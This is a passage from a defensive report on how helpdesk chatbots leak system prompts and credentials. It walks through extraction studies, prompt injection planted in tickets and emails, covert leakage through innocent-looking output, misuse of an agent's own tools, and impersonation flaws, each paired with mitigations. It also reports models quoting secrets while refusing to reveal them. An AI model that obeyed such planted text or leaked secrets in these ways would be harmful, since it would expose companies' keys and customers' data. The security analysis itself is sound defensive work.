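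An output filter that searches every reply for the exact key would have stopped nearly all of these leaks, because the code comes through the translation unchanged and the paper defines a capture as a reply that contains the exact code. The filter would be less effective against a real attacker. The NEVAN agent had no reason to disguise the code, but an attacker who ran into a filter would start asking for disguised versions.

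**Clerical and coding chores.** In 21 of these captures, the model filled in a form that called for every value in capitals. In the paper's example, the code also comes back in capitals, which does not fit the paper's requirement of an exact match. Without those 21, the total for the frozen catalogue would be 275 models, or 76%. Changing the capitalisation does little to protect the code, which contained 14 letters, so a thief would need at most 2^14, or 16,384, guesses to recover the original. A filter that compares replies with the key should ignore capitalisation, spaces and punctuation.

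In one attack, the attacker claims that part of the reply is hidden from the user and asks the model to think there. Several models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, recognized the trick but quoted the code while explaining that they must not reveal it. GPT-5 nano made the same mistake during a fake audit, naming the code in the same sentence in which it declined to reveal it. A company that judged these replies by their tone would count them as successful refusals. Filters should therefore check everything the model generates, including text that the web page hides.

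In role play, a model that refuses to reveal a secret code directly may still write it into a character's dialogue. Checking the finished text for the code catches this as well, since the fiction does not change the string.

A user can claim authority, for example by saying they are an auditor, and the model cannot check the claim. Tarnbrook could solve this by refusing to give anyone credentials through the chat, however senior their role, and by handling real audits elsewhere.

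### Which models held out

Half of the 50 models that did not reveal the secret are OpenAI's, including GPT-5, the GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 models, and GPT-6 Astra. Five are Anthropic's (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, Opus 5 and 5.5, and Sonnet 5.5) and five are Google's (two versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Flash models from 3.6 to 3.8). Three are Alibaba's Qwen models, and two are xAI's Grok 4.6 and 4.7. The other ten come from other companies, including Meta (Muse Glimmer) and Xiaomi (MiMo-V2.6-Pro).

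The makers' newest models generally did better than their predecessors. Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.5 gave up the secret, while Sonnet 5.5 and Grok 4.6 kept it. But GPT-5 also kept it, and the later GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 did not. Some of the 50 captured models are variants of one another, so they amount to fewer than 50 separate successes. The 50 include small, cheap models that a company might well choose for routine support, such as GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, as well as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the model that was running the attack.

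Zoppi Serpa and colleagues make clear that they counted a capture after a single success, so their results do not distinguish a model that leaks once in a thousand conversations from one that leaks every time. They did not repeat each attempt a set number of times, and they give no leak rate for any model. The code was also meaningless, and the system prompt did not call it an API key or a password. A model might guard something it recognises as a credential more closely, but this test did not check that.

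The setting was also simpler than a helpdesk, because the chatbots had no tools, retrieved documents or long list of support instructions. Some of the agent's requests specified a 16-character code, and an attacker at Tarnbrook would not know the length of the key. But many captures came from asking for a version of the whole system prompt, which doesn't require knowing the length. NEVAN is therefore strong evidence that chatbots don't reliably obey an order to keep a secret, but weak evidence of how often a particular helpdesk chatbot would leak one.

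### Leaks from applications in use

Yang and colleagues came closer to real conditions by attacking applications that other people had built and published. They chose 200 from each of six platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe and ByteDance's Coze. They collected adversarial queries from open security communities and sent each one to each application ten times.

The researchers could not see the real system prompts, so they asked the developers to confirm leaks where they could contact them. Otherwise, they counted a leak only if at least seven of the ten replies agreed in content and two researchers confirmed it separately. By this standard, 1,064 of the 1,200 applications (89%) leaked, with rates from 81% to 93.5% across platforms. The count could in principle be too high, because a model might invent the same false prompt seven times. It could also be too low, because it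 leaves out applications that leak only once or twice in ten attempts.

About 52% of the leaking applications had an instruction in their prompt against disclosure, so several hundred developers had anticipated the problem and their prompts still leaked. The figure doesn't measure how much such an instruction helps, because nobody can see how many of the applications that kept their prompts private also had one.

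Few of the leaked prompts contained anything like a remote-management credential. About 1.6%, or 17 applications, exposed access secrets, a category that included API keys, private server addresses and system identifiers. One popular travel planner's prompt contained a live key to Amap, a mapping service. Another 5.1% revealed workflow details such as the names of tools and the inputs they accept. These were public assistants, not helpdesks, and a company's internal chatbot might hold more secrets or fewer. Removing the key from the prompt would have protected the travel planner's developer regardless of what the model revealed.

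The platforms' responses suggest that they won't fix the leaks. All six acknowledged the reports, and Alibaba and Baidu classed the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities. OpenAI's published policy is that safety problems in models fit poorly in a bug bounty programme, because they aren't individual bugs that someone can fix directly.

*From Recon to Full System Prompt Exfiltration*, Akdag's poster at the hacker conference DEF CON 34, describes an attack on a production support chatbot. Akdag had permission under a bug bounty programme and used only a browser, with no login or exploit code. In five stages, each exploiting a separate design failure, he extracted the complete system prompt, details of the infrastructure behind the chatbot and the definitions of its internal tools. The abstract does not identify the company or the individual stages. It lists no credential among what he obtained,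 so it adds little evidence that keys leak this way. The attack does show that a stranger can map a live support chatbot from the chat window, including the list of tools and inputs that an attacker would want before trying to misuse them. Requiring a login would not have fixed the five failures, but it would have tied the attempt to an account that the company could block.

### Secrets that leave in pieces

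An attacker can sometimes recover a secret without the model writing it down. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight commercial models a number to protect and first asked for it directly. The models refused in all 160 attempts. The researchers then sent harmless, unrelated requests and recovered the number from the replies.

This worked because a model that must protect a value tends to avoid it elsewhere, which shifts its other output slightly in a way that depends on the value. The researchers queried the same public model with numbers of their own choosing and trained a small program to guess the number from the replies. They then ran the program on replies from a model whose number they did not know. With two-digit numbers, the program was right every time for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four digits, it recovered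 the whole number in 82% of cases for Opus. Replies from GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast leaked nothing measurable at four digits or more.

Opus leaked more under a longer secrecy order. The program identified 64% of Opus's digits under a long, detailed confidentiality policy, but did no better than chance (10%) under a one-line order. A developer who responds to a leak by writing a longer rule could make this kind of leak worse.

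The method works only if the attacker knows the secret's length and the system prompt names the value it protects. The tests used only digits, and accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, to 41% per digit for eight-digit numbers on Gemini. One-time codes for remote-support sessions are short and often numeric, so they are more exposed than a long RMM API key. A code that expires in minutes and locks after a few wrong guesses would leave the attacker little chance to use a partial answer.

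In a more aggressive version, Fairoze and colleagues used prompt injection to make a personal assistant encode a nine-digit US Social Security number in an agreed feature of otherwise innocent output. On Opus, they recovered the leading digit in 97% of trials, and the remaining eight in 77% of those. Asking the same assistant directly for the number never worked. In either version, a filter that searches the output for the number would find nothing to block.

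Refusals can leak a secret in the same way. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues found this with Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which had withstood every attempt to extract its code. They asked it to repeat lists of random three-character strings. It repeated all 20 lists unrelated to the code but refused 8 of 20 that included the code's first three characters. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused 10 of 20 such lists, and Gemini 3.8 Flash refused none. The models had been told not to confirm or deny guesses, but two of them confirmed one by refusing more often when it was correct. The sample was small, and the researchers did not recover MiMo's full code this way. Still, an attacker who could check three characters at a time would need far fewer guesses than one who had to guess the whole code at once.

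Piecemeal attacks are also hard to spot, because many detectors judge one message at a time and each message looks innocent. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, 2026) describes a detector that looks for relationships between a user's successive questions. In Nayan's own tests on multi-turn conversations, it missed no attacks and raised few false alarms. Detection is harder at a helpdesk, where nearly all conversations are honest and even a low false-alarm rate could produce more false alarms than there are real attacks. Limiting how many messages one account can send would slow all of these attacks, since each needs many replies.

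### Why persistence pays

A single attempt may have a very small chance of success, but attempts take almost no effort. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. If the result of one attempt doesn't affect the next, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With a 1% chance per attempt, 200 attempts give 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%.

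| Chance per attempt | After 20 attempts | After 200 attempts | After 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 18% | 63% |
| 1% | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 64% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

So a vendor's claim that its chatbot resists 99% of attacks should worry a buyer more than it reassures them, at least if the chatbot holds a key and anyone can use it. The number of attempts, n, also includes everyone's attempts across the 40 firms Tarnbrook serves, whether one attacker uses several employees' accounts or several attackers work independently.

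Some of the 50 models that survived NEVAN may have needed more attempts. After the easy captures, the agent held about 2,700 more conversations, roughly 50 for each remaining model, and made one more capture. By the same formula, a model that leaks in 1% of conversations would get through 50 without a leak about 60% of the time.

Real attempts are not independent, however, so the formula can err in either direction. It overstates the danger when success depends more on the chatbot than on luck. Suppose one chatbot in a hundred leaks on every attempt and the other 99 never leak. The average chance per attempt is still 1%, but 200 attempts against a randomly chosen chatbot succeed 1% of the time, not 87%. The findings of Yang and colleagues suggest that something like this happens in practice, since the same query often drew the same leak in at least seven of ten attempts. An attacker whose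 request fails would probably do better to try a new kind of request than to send the same one again.

The formula underestimates the danger when the attacker learns from each refusal what to avoid, because later attempts may then have a better chance than the first. When Fairoze and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6, they recovered the whole four-digit number in 82% of cases by choosing each question in light of the digits they already had, against 44% with fixed questions. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the adaptive approach did worse than fixed questions. Attempts within one chat also affect each other, because the earlier exchanges stay in the context. A past refusal may make another more likely, and a past agreement may make one less likely. An attacker can start a new chat to clear the refusals.

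Tarnbrook can lower either p, the chance that one attempt causes a leak, or n, the number of attempts. Better training and a better-worded instruction may lower p, and a drop from 1% to 0.1% cuts the chance of a leak over 200 attempts from 87% to 18%, though more attempts would raise it again. Requiring a login, capping messages per account and suspending accounts after repeated refusals would limit n. If Tarnbrook changed the key every week, a leaked key would stop working within a week. Moving the key out of the context would make p zero for this kind of attack, though the attacker could still try to make the chatbot's tools use the key.

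## How the chatbot's own tools are turned to fetch credentials

Tarnbrook's developer eventually moves the RMM API key out of the system prompt and into the RMM tool's settings, where the model can't read it. But the chatbot can still do whatever the key allows, and it can reach other credentials, such as an administrator password in a computer's record, a token in a database, or a key in a script that a technician left on a server. An attacker who wants one of these has to get the chatbot to fetch it.

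Some attackers won't bother to fetch credentials, because they can already run commands on clients' computers if the RMM tool runs scripts and they control the requests sent to it. A stolen credential is still useful, mainly because it works without the chatbot.

### From planted text to a stolen result

The attacker's text first has to reach the model. The chat window is the simplest route. A ticket, an email or a page in the search index takes longer, because the model reads it only when someone's question brings it up or a scheduled job processes the queue, possibly with nobody watching. (How easily a stranger can write to a shared support inbox, or file a ticket under an employee's name, is a matter for the next section.)

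The model then calls a tool that the developer provided for legitimate work, and the call has the same form as a legitimate one. The tool signs in with its own account, as Tarnbrook's RMM tool does. The system it connects to checks what that account may do, but has no information about whose text prompted the request.

Finally, the stolen data has to reach the attacker. If the attacker is the one chatting, the reply is enough. Otherwise the chatbot has to email the data, post it in a ticket comment that the attacker can read, or write a link or image whose address contains it. With a link or image, the data leaves when the reader's browser requests that address.

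An attacker needs all of these steps to work, so a company can stop the attack by blocking any one of them. But it can't count on noticing the theft, because the log shows only permitted calls from the chatbot's own account.

### A deputy with too much authority

The term "confused deputy" comes from Norm Hardy, who described the problem in 1988. His example was a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also tell it where to put debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the company's billing records. The user wasn't allowed to write to that file, but the compiler was, and nothing in the request separated the user's authority from the compiler's.

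A helpdesk chatbot is easier to manipulate than the deputy in Hardy's example, where the user could choose only a file name. Text that reaches the chatbot's model can influence which tool it calls, with what values and in what order.

Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) shows that an attacker may not need injection. The security company built a travel-booking agent in Copilot Studio and gave it a file of invented customers and card numbers. One of the agent's tools fetched a single reservation by number, which the researchers expected would limit each customer to one booking. When they asked for reservations 23 to 25, the agent used the tool repeatedly and returned the card details for all three. A plain request for a list of the agent's tools failed, but an injection worked. Another injection cut the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0, because the tool that changed travel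 dates could also write to the price field.

This was a test with fake data, and Tenable reports no response from Microsoft. There may have been little for Microsoft to fix, since the missing check was in an agent that Tenable had configured. A few lines of code comparing the reservation's owner with the signed-in customer would have protected the card numbers, as would blocking the tool from writing to the price field for the price. A helpdesk tool that accepts any computer name and returns the whole record has the same fault, but it exposes an administrator password instead of a card number.

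The closest case to a helpdesk leaking its own credentials comes from a red-team exercise, an authorised attack that tests defences. Beede's *Confused Deputies in Slack* summarises a month of attacks on two live assistants that employees were using in Slack, one for IT and security and one for developers. Both acted through service accounts with more rights than the employee who was asking. In threads with several participants, the agent leaked other employees' Gmail and Zoom data. Prompt injection also led to tool misuse, including "partial disclosure of service-account credentials".

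"Partial" might mean a fragment of one key or some of several keys, and the abstract gives no success rates or vendor response. Beede also found that an agent could still reach GitHub after someone had disconnected it, so companies that rely on disconnection to end an agent's access should test that it works. If the tools had acted with the requesting employee's permissions, the first fault would not have occurred and the injections could have reached less.

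Keeping the key in a vault doesn't solve the confused deputy problem either, because the chatbot can still use the key. Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats with and without the vault that their company sells. They used their own judgement to rate likelihood and impact on five-point scales, then multiplied the two. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for a connection with too many rights fell only from 20 to 15. The smaller improvement is more believable, since they had a commercial reason to report a larger one.

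### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

Developers often approve each of a chatbot's abilities separately, and each can look reasonable, but the danger comes from combining them. The software developer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send information out. *The Framing Gap* (2026) describes nearly the same combination. A chatbot that reads strangers' emails may still be misled, but it can't leak private tickets if it can't read them or has no way to send information out.

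A helpdesk chatbot needs company data to answer questions, and it exists to read what people send it. If outsiders can chat with it, its replies can also send them that data. All three conditions are hard to remove from a helpdesk.

*The Framing Gap* also tested how much a rule against disclosure helps when all three are present. Ten classes of planted instruction succeeded in 19.5% of attempts against a small Llama model, 10% against GPT-4o mini and none against GPT-4o. The researchers then reworded the instructions to read like part of the task's specification. In a set-up where the basic attacks had all failed, the reworded ones succeeded 31.9% of the time with a confidentiality rule and 38.1% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The percentages depend on the wordings the researchers chose, and the models are older, but the rule seems to have helped very little.

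Zenity's *AgentFlayer* shows all three ingredients in one customer-service agent. Zenity, an AI-agent security company, built a simplified replica of an agent that McKinsey had made in Copilot Studio and Microsoft had featured on its YouTube channel. The replica acted on any email arriving in its inbox, without anyone at the receiving end clicking anything. One email persuaded it to reveal the names of its data sources and tools. A later email got it to send back the entire contents of a customer-support file. Another got it to query its Salesforce customer database and send dozens of full records to the attacker's address.

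All the data was test data, so no McKinsey customer lost anything. Zenity reported the problem to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft rated it critical, closed the case with a fix on 24 April and paid an $8,000 bounty. From its own tests, Zenity concluded that the fix was mainly a classifier, a program that tries to recognise and block injected instructions, and it says other wordings will get through. It advises builders to list the exact addresses that can trigger an agent, which helps if the mail system also catches forged senders. Limiting the email tool to the company's own employees would have kept the agent from sending the data to outsiders, but it would also have prevented direct replies to customers.

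The case closest to an ordinary helpdesk involves Jira Service Management, Atlassian's ticket system. In May 2025 Atlassian launched a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to other software, so that support staff could have a model summarise and answer tickets. The next month Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025) demonstrated an attack on this setup for the security company Cato Networks, in *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. An outsider filed a ticket containing planted instructions, and a support engineer asked Claude Sonnet, connected through Atlassian's server, to help with it. According to PromptRiskDB's *Living Off AI*, which reproduces a public record of the case, the model collected the details of other tickets and posted them in a reply that the outsider could read.

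The record lists this as an exercise, so it used real products but wasn't an attack on an unsuspecting company. Neither Waizel and colleagues nor Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks* reports a response from Atlassian.

The model was using the engineer's permissions, which covered all of those tickets. Signing in each employee separately would have prevented much of what Beede found in Slack, but it doesn't help when the employee is honest and the malicious text comes from someone else. Since technicians often leave passwords in old tickets, stolen tickets can easily expose credentials. Cato recommends a rule that blocks, or at least flags, any call that creates, adds or edits something, and it sells a product that applies such rules. An engineer who had to approve the reply before it went out would probably have noticed other customers' tickets in it.

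Cybernews' *Lenovo "Lena" AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025) explains how an attack on Lena, Lenovo's live public support chatbot, leaked session cookies through a web browser. The researchers sent one message of about 400 characters that asked a product question and told the chatbot to format its answer as a web page. The answer contained code that sent the reader's cookies to the researchers' server, and Lenovo's software stored the answer in the conversation history without removing the code. When the attacker asked for a human, the support employee's browser would load the conversation and run the code.

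The cookie came from the browser of the person who opened the chat. It was never in the context of Lena's model, and none of the model's tools fetched it. Cybernews describes logging in with a stolen cookie only as a possible attack, and it didn't try to run commands on Lenovo's systems. ITPro's *Flaw in Lenovo's customer service AI chatbot* reports that the researchers found and disclosed the flaw on 22 July 2025, Lenovo acknowledged it on 6 August, and a fix was in place by 18 August. Web developers have known about the underlying fault, cross-site scripting, for decades. They prevent it by displaying outside text as text, so that the browser never runs it, and a chatbot's output needs the same treatment.

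### Return-to-tool

Park, a researcher at Trend Micro's TrendAI, calls attacks like Zenity's "return-to-tool" in *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*. Park defines this as a kind of indirect injection that makes an agent call its authorised tools against the person or company it serves. The name alludes to return-oriented programming, an older technique in which an attacker strings together fragments of code already present in a program instead of adding new code. In a return-to-tool attack, the planted text strings together the agent's approved tools in the same way.

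Park uses the idea to explain why common defences miss these attacks. A web firewall looks for hostile code, but the injected text reads like a polite complaint about a login. Running the agent in a container, which isolates it from the rest of the machine, doesn't help when the agent is permitted to use the tools it misuses. Park also argues that role-based access control decides which database tables an account can open, but not which rows within them. This is too strong, because PostgreSQL, the database in TrendAI's demonstrations, can restrict rows as well if the surrounding software tells it which customer is asking. Many companies don't set this up, which is perhaps what Park has in mind. The term "confused deputy" already covers most of return-to-tool, but an attacker can now steer the deputy with an ordinary paragraph in a ticket.

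TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II* describes a simulated attack of this kind, in which an AI agent read support tickets from a database and answered in comments that the customer could see. The same database had a table of login tokens, session tokens and API keys, which the agent's service account could read. Posing as a customer, the researchers filed a ticket worded like an internal procedure. The agent responded with two database calls that read every token and wrote them all into the comments.

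The agent reached the database through an MCP server advertised as read-only. The attack depended on a known flaw that let a caller bypass that restriction. Docker Hub, a public library of packaged software, still offered the vulnerable version, which users had downloaded more than 100,000 times. TrendAI reported it on 28 January 2026. Docker confirmed the finding two days later and then removed the package.

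The simulation is slightly odd because the agent's ordinary job was to answer customers, and a truly read-only connection would have prevented that too. A real support agent would need an approved way to post replies, and an attacker could then use that instead of the flaw. The more useful lesson is that the service account had more access than it needed. Sorting tickets doesn't require everyone's API keys, and the attack would have failed if the account couldn't read the table that held them.

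TrendAI also simulated an agent that reads passport images, and used another model to generate 200 planted instructions. It tested each one on 13 models, for 2,600 runs. Most of the vendors had at least one model that leaked other customers' records in full or in part. One successful instruction didn't name any tool, and the model inferred which one the task required. Hiding the names of a chatbot's tools therefore isn't much protection.

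### How often models give up passwords

Demonstrations show that an attack can work but not how often it does. Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*. They used banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives a model simulated tools and plants an attacker's instructions in what the tools return. The model saw personal details while handling a customer's request, such as a payment, and the planted text told the model to email some of those details to an attacker. The researchers tested four versions of this instruction on 16 tasks with six models.

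The attack succeeded about 20% of the time on average, counting any leaked detail as a success. Passwords were leaked much less often than other data.

| What the planted text asked for | Result |
|---|---|
| Personal details but no password | The most effective version; it succeeded 93% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| The password alone | Never worked, except against Llama 4 |
| The password and one other detail | GPT-3.5 Turbo gave up the password in 18.75% of cases and Llama 4 in 12.5%; the other four models never did |
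| The password and two other details | Four of the six models gave up the password at least once |

Alizadeh and colleagues think safety training probably made the models wary of the word "password". If so, the wariness was shallow, since asking for a password along with two harmless details weakened it in several models. A helpdesk's credentials don't always have obvious names. An unattended-access code in a field labelled "remote ID" might not trigger the same caution, though the researchers did get similar results with other highly sensitive data.

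After 32 tasks were added, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded about 15% of the time on average, and more often on tasks involving account information and authorisation, which resemble much of a helpdesk's work. Two defences that had stopped every attack on the original 16 tasks let some through on the larger set. The percentages are out of date because most of these models are two or more generations old. The attacker also used fixed wordings, and knowing the names of the customer and the model raised the success rate by about four percentage points.

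Three measurements from 2026 are more current, though none repeats the same test. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports the largest, a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts to plant instructions that would make a model act harmfully without any sign of it in the final reply. They succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). The scenarios covered many kinds of harm, not just stolen credentials. The 0.5% rate is a great improvement, but an attacker who gets 200 independent tries at that rate still has a 63% chance of at least one success.

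*Bad Memory* (2026) tested credential theft by planting instructions in files that an AI agent reads at the start of a session. The instructions sometimes made GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku leak credentials, but never the stronger GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. There were only ten trials for each combination, though, and a model that leaks one time in ten would show no leaks in ten trials about a third of the time. In the same tests, instructions to use a tool without permission often worked on almost all the models, including the stronger ones. That result may matter more to Tarnbrook than the lack of credential leaks from the stronger models, because its RMM tool can run scripts.

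The third measurement, *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026), tested deception instead of planted instructions. It gave seven models login details for invented services and put them in front of fake sign-in pages. No text told the models to ignore their instructions. When the user supplied a link and asked the model to sign in, the models gave credentials to the wrong destination in 19.9% (Claude Sonnet 5) to 76.7% (Llama 3.1 8B) of the phishing cases. When the user only asked the model to sort an inbox, the rate fell for every model, to 1.8% for both Claude models. But the models also left genuine requests in the inbox undone, including 88.3% of them for Claude Opus 4.8.

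Opus 4.8 failed 31.2% of fake cases when asked to sign in, but that rate would drop to about 23% without the cases that used the service's genuine address over an unencrypted connection. It failed 90.6% of those unencrypted cases, against 9.4% of cases with a misspelled address. A reader might reasonably call the unencrypted failures a lapse of caution, since the password would go to the right company, though anyone on the network path could read it.

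When GPT-5-mini was given the official address and told to compare it with the page's address, its leaks fell from 71.9% to 22.4% and it completed more genuine requests. Ordinary code can make the same comparison every time, so a helpdesk chatbot that signs in to suppliers' websites shouldn't leave it to the model. Together, the 2026 results suggest that the best current models rarely reveal a password when crudely ordered to, but quite often type it into a convincing fake form.

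### One ticket's path to an RMM key

Suppose Tarnbrook has since let its chatbot post updates on open tickets, which the ticket system emails to whoever filed them. The chatbot's permissions are otherwise unchanged. A technician once left a setup script containing an RMM API key on a server at a law firm that Tarnbrook looks after. An outsider guesses that such scripts exist and files a ticket.

| What happens | What would have stopped it |
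|---|---|
| The outsider emails the dental practice's ticket address, and the system files the message as a complaint about the appointment program | Accepting tickets only from people whose identity the system has checked |
| A receptionist at another practice reports the same fault, and the ticket search puts the outsider's ticket in the model's context | Searching only the receptionist's own firm's tickets, or only articles that staff have checked |
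| The model follows the planted text and asks the RMM tool to look for setup scripts on other firms' servers | Possibly a better-trained model or a classifier, but neither is certain |
| The tool accepts the request | Code that compares the requested computer with the receptionist's firm |
| The console runs the search, because the service account covers every client | A separate account for each client, or an account that can run only a few approved scripts |
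| The search finds the key at the law firm | Removing setup scripts, and the keys in them, when a job is finished |
| The tool returns the key to the model | Code that removes recognisable keys from tool results |
| The model posts the key as an update on the outsider's ticket | Allowing updates only on the receptionist's own ticket, and running the output filter on updates as well as on chat replies |
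| The outsider uses the key from their own computer | A console that accepts the key only from Tarnbrook's network addresses |

Only the third check depends on the model's judgement. The others are ordinary code, settings or housekeeping, and any one of them would have kept the outsider from using this key. But the first two checks wouldn't stop a dishonest employee of a client firm, who can file a genuine ticket and chat with the bot directly. The comparison in the fourth row would still work, and it's among the easiest to add if Tarnbrook already knows which firm each employee belongs to and which computers each firm owns.

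The receptionist gets a correct answer about the appointment program and has no reason to report anything. If the console accepts the key from anywhere, Tarnbrook's first sign of trouble may be a login from an unfamiliar address.

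## How an attacker passes as someone entitled to access

Suppose Tarnbrook now lets its chatbot reset forgotten passwords for employees of client firms and issue the one-time codes that start remote sessions. Because the chatbot now hands out credentials in normal use, an attacker can get them by passing as someone entitled to them, without making the chatbot break a rule.

### Identity, proof and permission

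A receptionist at the dental practice identifies herself by giving a name, an email address or a staff number. This is only a claim, which anyone who knows those details can make. Authentication checks the claim against something an impostor shouldn't have, such as a password, a registered phone or a security key. Authorisation determines what the person may do. Once Tarnbrook has authenticated the receptionist, she may reset her own password but not start a session on the law firm's server.

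A model can't authenticate anyone from what they write. If the receptionist and an impostor send the same messages, the model's context is identical in both cases, and so are the probabilities of its possible replies. No training could therefore make it help her and refuse the impostor. Details such as a manager's name or the history of a broken printer make a claim more convincing, but they don't authenticate the sender, because an attacker can often collect them from a website or a call to the front desk.

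Even a password doesn't let the model authenticate users reliably, although an impostor can't type one they don't know. If the model compares the typed password with the correct one, the correct one has to be in its context, where the same requests for translations and completed forms that worked in the NEVAN audit could extract it. If ordinary code makes the comparison, the code authenticates the user and the model only passes a message along.

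The result of the sign-in check also needs to travel through a channel that users can't write to. If the software only adds a line to the context confirming that the user has signed in, an attacker can type a similar line, and the model may not tell the two apart. The password-reset tool should therefore take the user's identity from the login session, not from the model.

### Trusting a sender's address

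Inti De Ceukelaire, the researcher who got customer-service chatbots to send phishing emails, presented his methods at DEF CON 34. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes them for the bug-bounty platform Intigriti. The article doesn't say how many chatbots he tested, so it is good evidence of what can go wrong but not of how often.

Many chatbots also answer email, and some accept the sender's address as proof of identity, although it is easy to forge. Some chatbots looked up the account for the forged address and acted on it. Sometimes the attacker could also read the reply, because the chatbot also sent it to an address the attacker had copied in.

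Companies should have their mail systems check whether a message really came from the domain it names, but these checks have gaps. A message can name more than one sender, and the mail server may check one address while the chatbot looks up the account for another. An out-of-office reply passes the checks because it really does come from the victim's mail server, but it may repeat words that the attacker wrote. Tarnbrook could reject messages with several senders, ignore automatic replies and send answers only to the address already on the account. Answering only general questions by email and requiring a login for everything else would be safer still.

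In another of De Ceukelaire's attacks, the attacker signed in as themselves, using an unusual but valid email address. The mail system ignored part of the address, but the program that looked up accounts acted on that part and returned somebody else's profile. The program can prevent this by looking up the account using an internal number from the login session instead of text the user supplied.

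### One key for every ServiceNow customer

ServiceNow's ticket system trusted email addresses in a more dangerous way. Employees can reach its Virtual Agent chatbot from other programs, such as Slack and Teams. ServiceNow then has to authenticate the program that sent each message and identify the employee who wrote it. In October 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found that some connections for AI agents did both badly.

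According to AppOmni's *Agentic AI security vulnerability*, these connections came with the same secret key at every customer, and the key never changed. Anyone with the key could give an employee's email address, and ServiceNow would treat the conversation as that employee's without asking for a password or a second login factor. The company's usual login protections therefore had no effect. A different key for each customer would have helped, but a key like this identifies only the program that is calling, not the person using it.

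Costello considered the impersonation fairly minor by itself. An impostor could write to support staff under another person's name, but the replies went to an address the impostor didn't control. The AI agents made it serious, because ServiceNow had given customers an example agent that could create records in any database table. Posing as an administrator, Costello got this agent to create a new account with administrator rights. He then set a password for the account through the normal reset page and logged in. An intruder with that access could read every ticket, including any passwords that technicians had left in them.

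The agent was set to ask for confirmation before each change. Costello couldn't see the requests, but he estimated when they would arrive and sent his approval. Asking for confirmation can catch a model's mistakes, but it doesn't stop an impostor who gives the confirmation himself.

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. A week later, after replacing the keys and removing the example agent, ServiceNow updated most of the installations it hosts. The flaw's entry in MITRE's public vulnerability catalogue, *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), appeared on 12 January. ServiceNow confirms in its advisory, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), that an "unauthenticated user" could impersonate someone else and do whatever that person was entitled to do. CyberScoop reports a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and says ServiceNow has no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw before the fix. The lack of evidence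 is only moderately reassuring, because the system processed an impostor's actions under the employee's identity, so an attack would have been easy to overlook.

AppOmni sells protection for ServiceNow's AI agents, so readers should be cautious about its claim that this is the most severe AI-driven vulnerability yet found. Its advice is sound, though. Companies should require a second factor when an outside identity is linked to an employee's account, and test that the linking script checks it, because changing the setting alone is not enough. They should also switch off unused agents, because Costello found that an active agent could run even if no one had made it available in any chat.

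### Meta and the Instagram accounts

The Instagram takeovers also depended on an unchecked email address. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, explains that locked-out users could ask the AI-assisted support tool to email them a password reset link. The system should have confirmed that the address was already on the account, but a bug "in a separate code path" prevented this, and the system sent the link to whatever address the requester gave.

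Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video, released on Telegram by pro-Iran hackers, that instead shows the assistant first attaching the new address to the account. In both versions, the requester chose where the code would be sent. Receiving a code at an address shows that someone controls the address, but it is evidence that they own the account only if the owner registered the address beforehand.

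Willison (2026) thought the case hardly qualified as prompt injection. Meta says the tool itself worked as intended. It has an obvious interest in blaming an ordinary bug rather than its AI, but its explanation fits the published accounts, and it has promised to repair the address check before it relaunches the tool.

The best-known takeovers happened over one weekend, but the problem began much earlier. Meta's filing in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to 17 April, more than six weeks before Meta discovered it on 31 May. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) cites a report by the news site 404 Media that Telegram users had been discussing the flaw since March. That month, Meta advertised that its AI support could spot takeovers from signs such as a new location and a changed password, according to the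 Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2026).

The Maine filing lists 20,225 people affected. SecurityWeek explains that the true number may be lower, because Meta counted accounts that an outsider had probably entered after a reset, and in some cases that person may have been the owner. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) gives a much higher figure, but the filing is the better source because Meta's own lawyer submitted it.

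The thieves could reset the password of an account that had a second login factor, but they couldn't get in. A helpdesk gets the same protection only if the chat that resets the password can't also reset the second factor.

### Guessing codes by chat and by phone

A one-time code sent to an address the owner has already registered is a form of authentication, but the code is short, so its strength depends on how many guesses the system allows. One chatbot that De Ceukelaire tested blocked repeated guessing, but it counted guesses separately for each spelling of the email address, so typing the same address in another valid form gave him three more.

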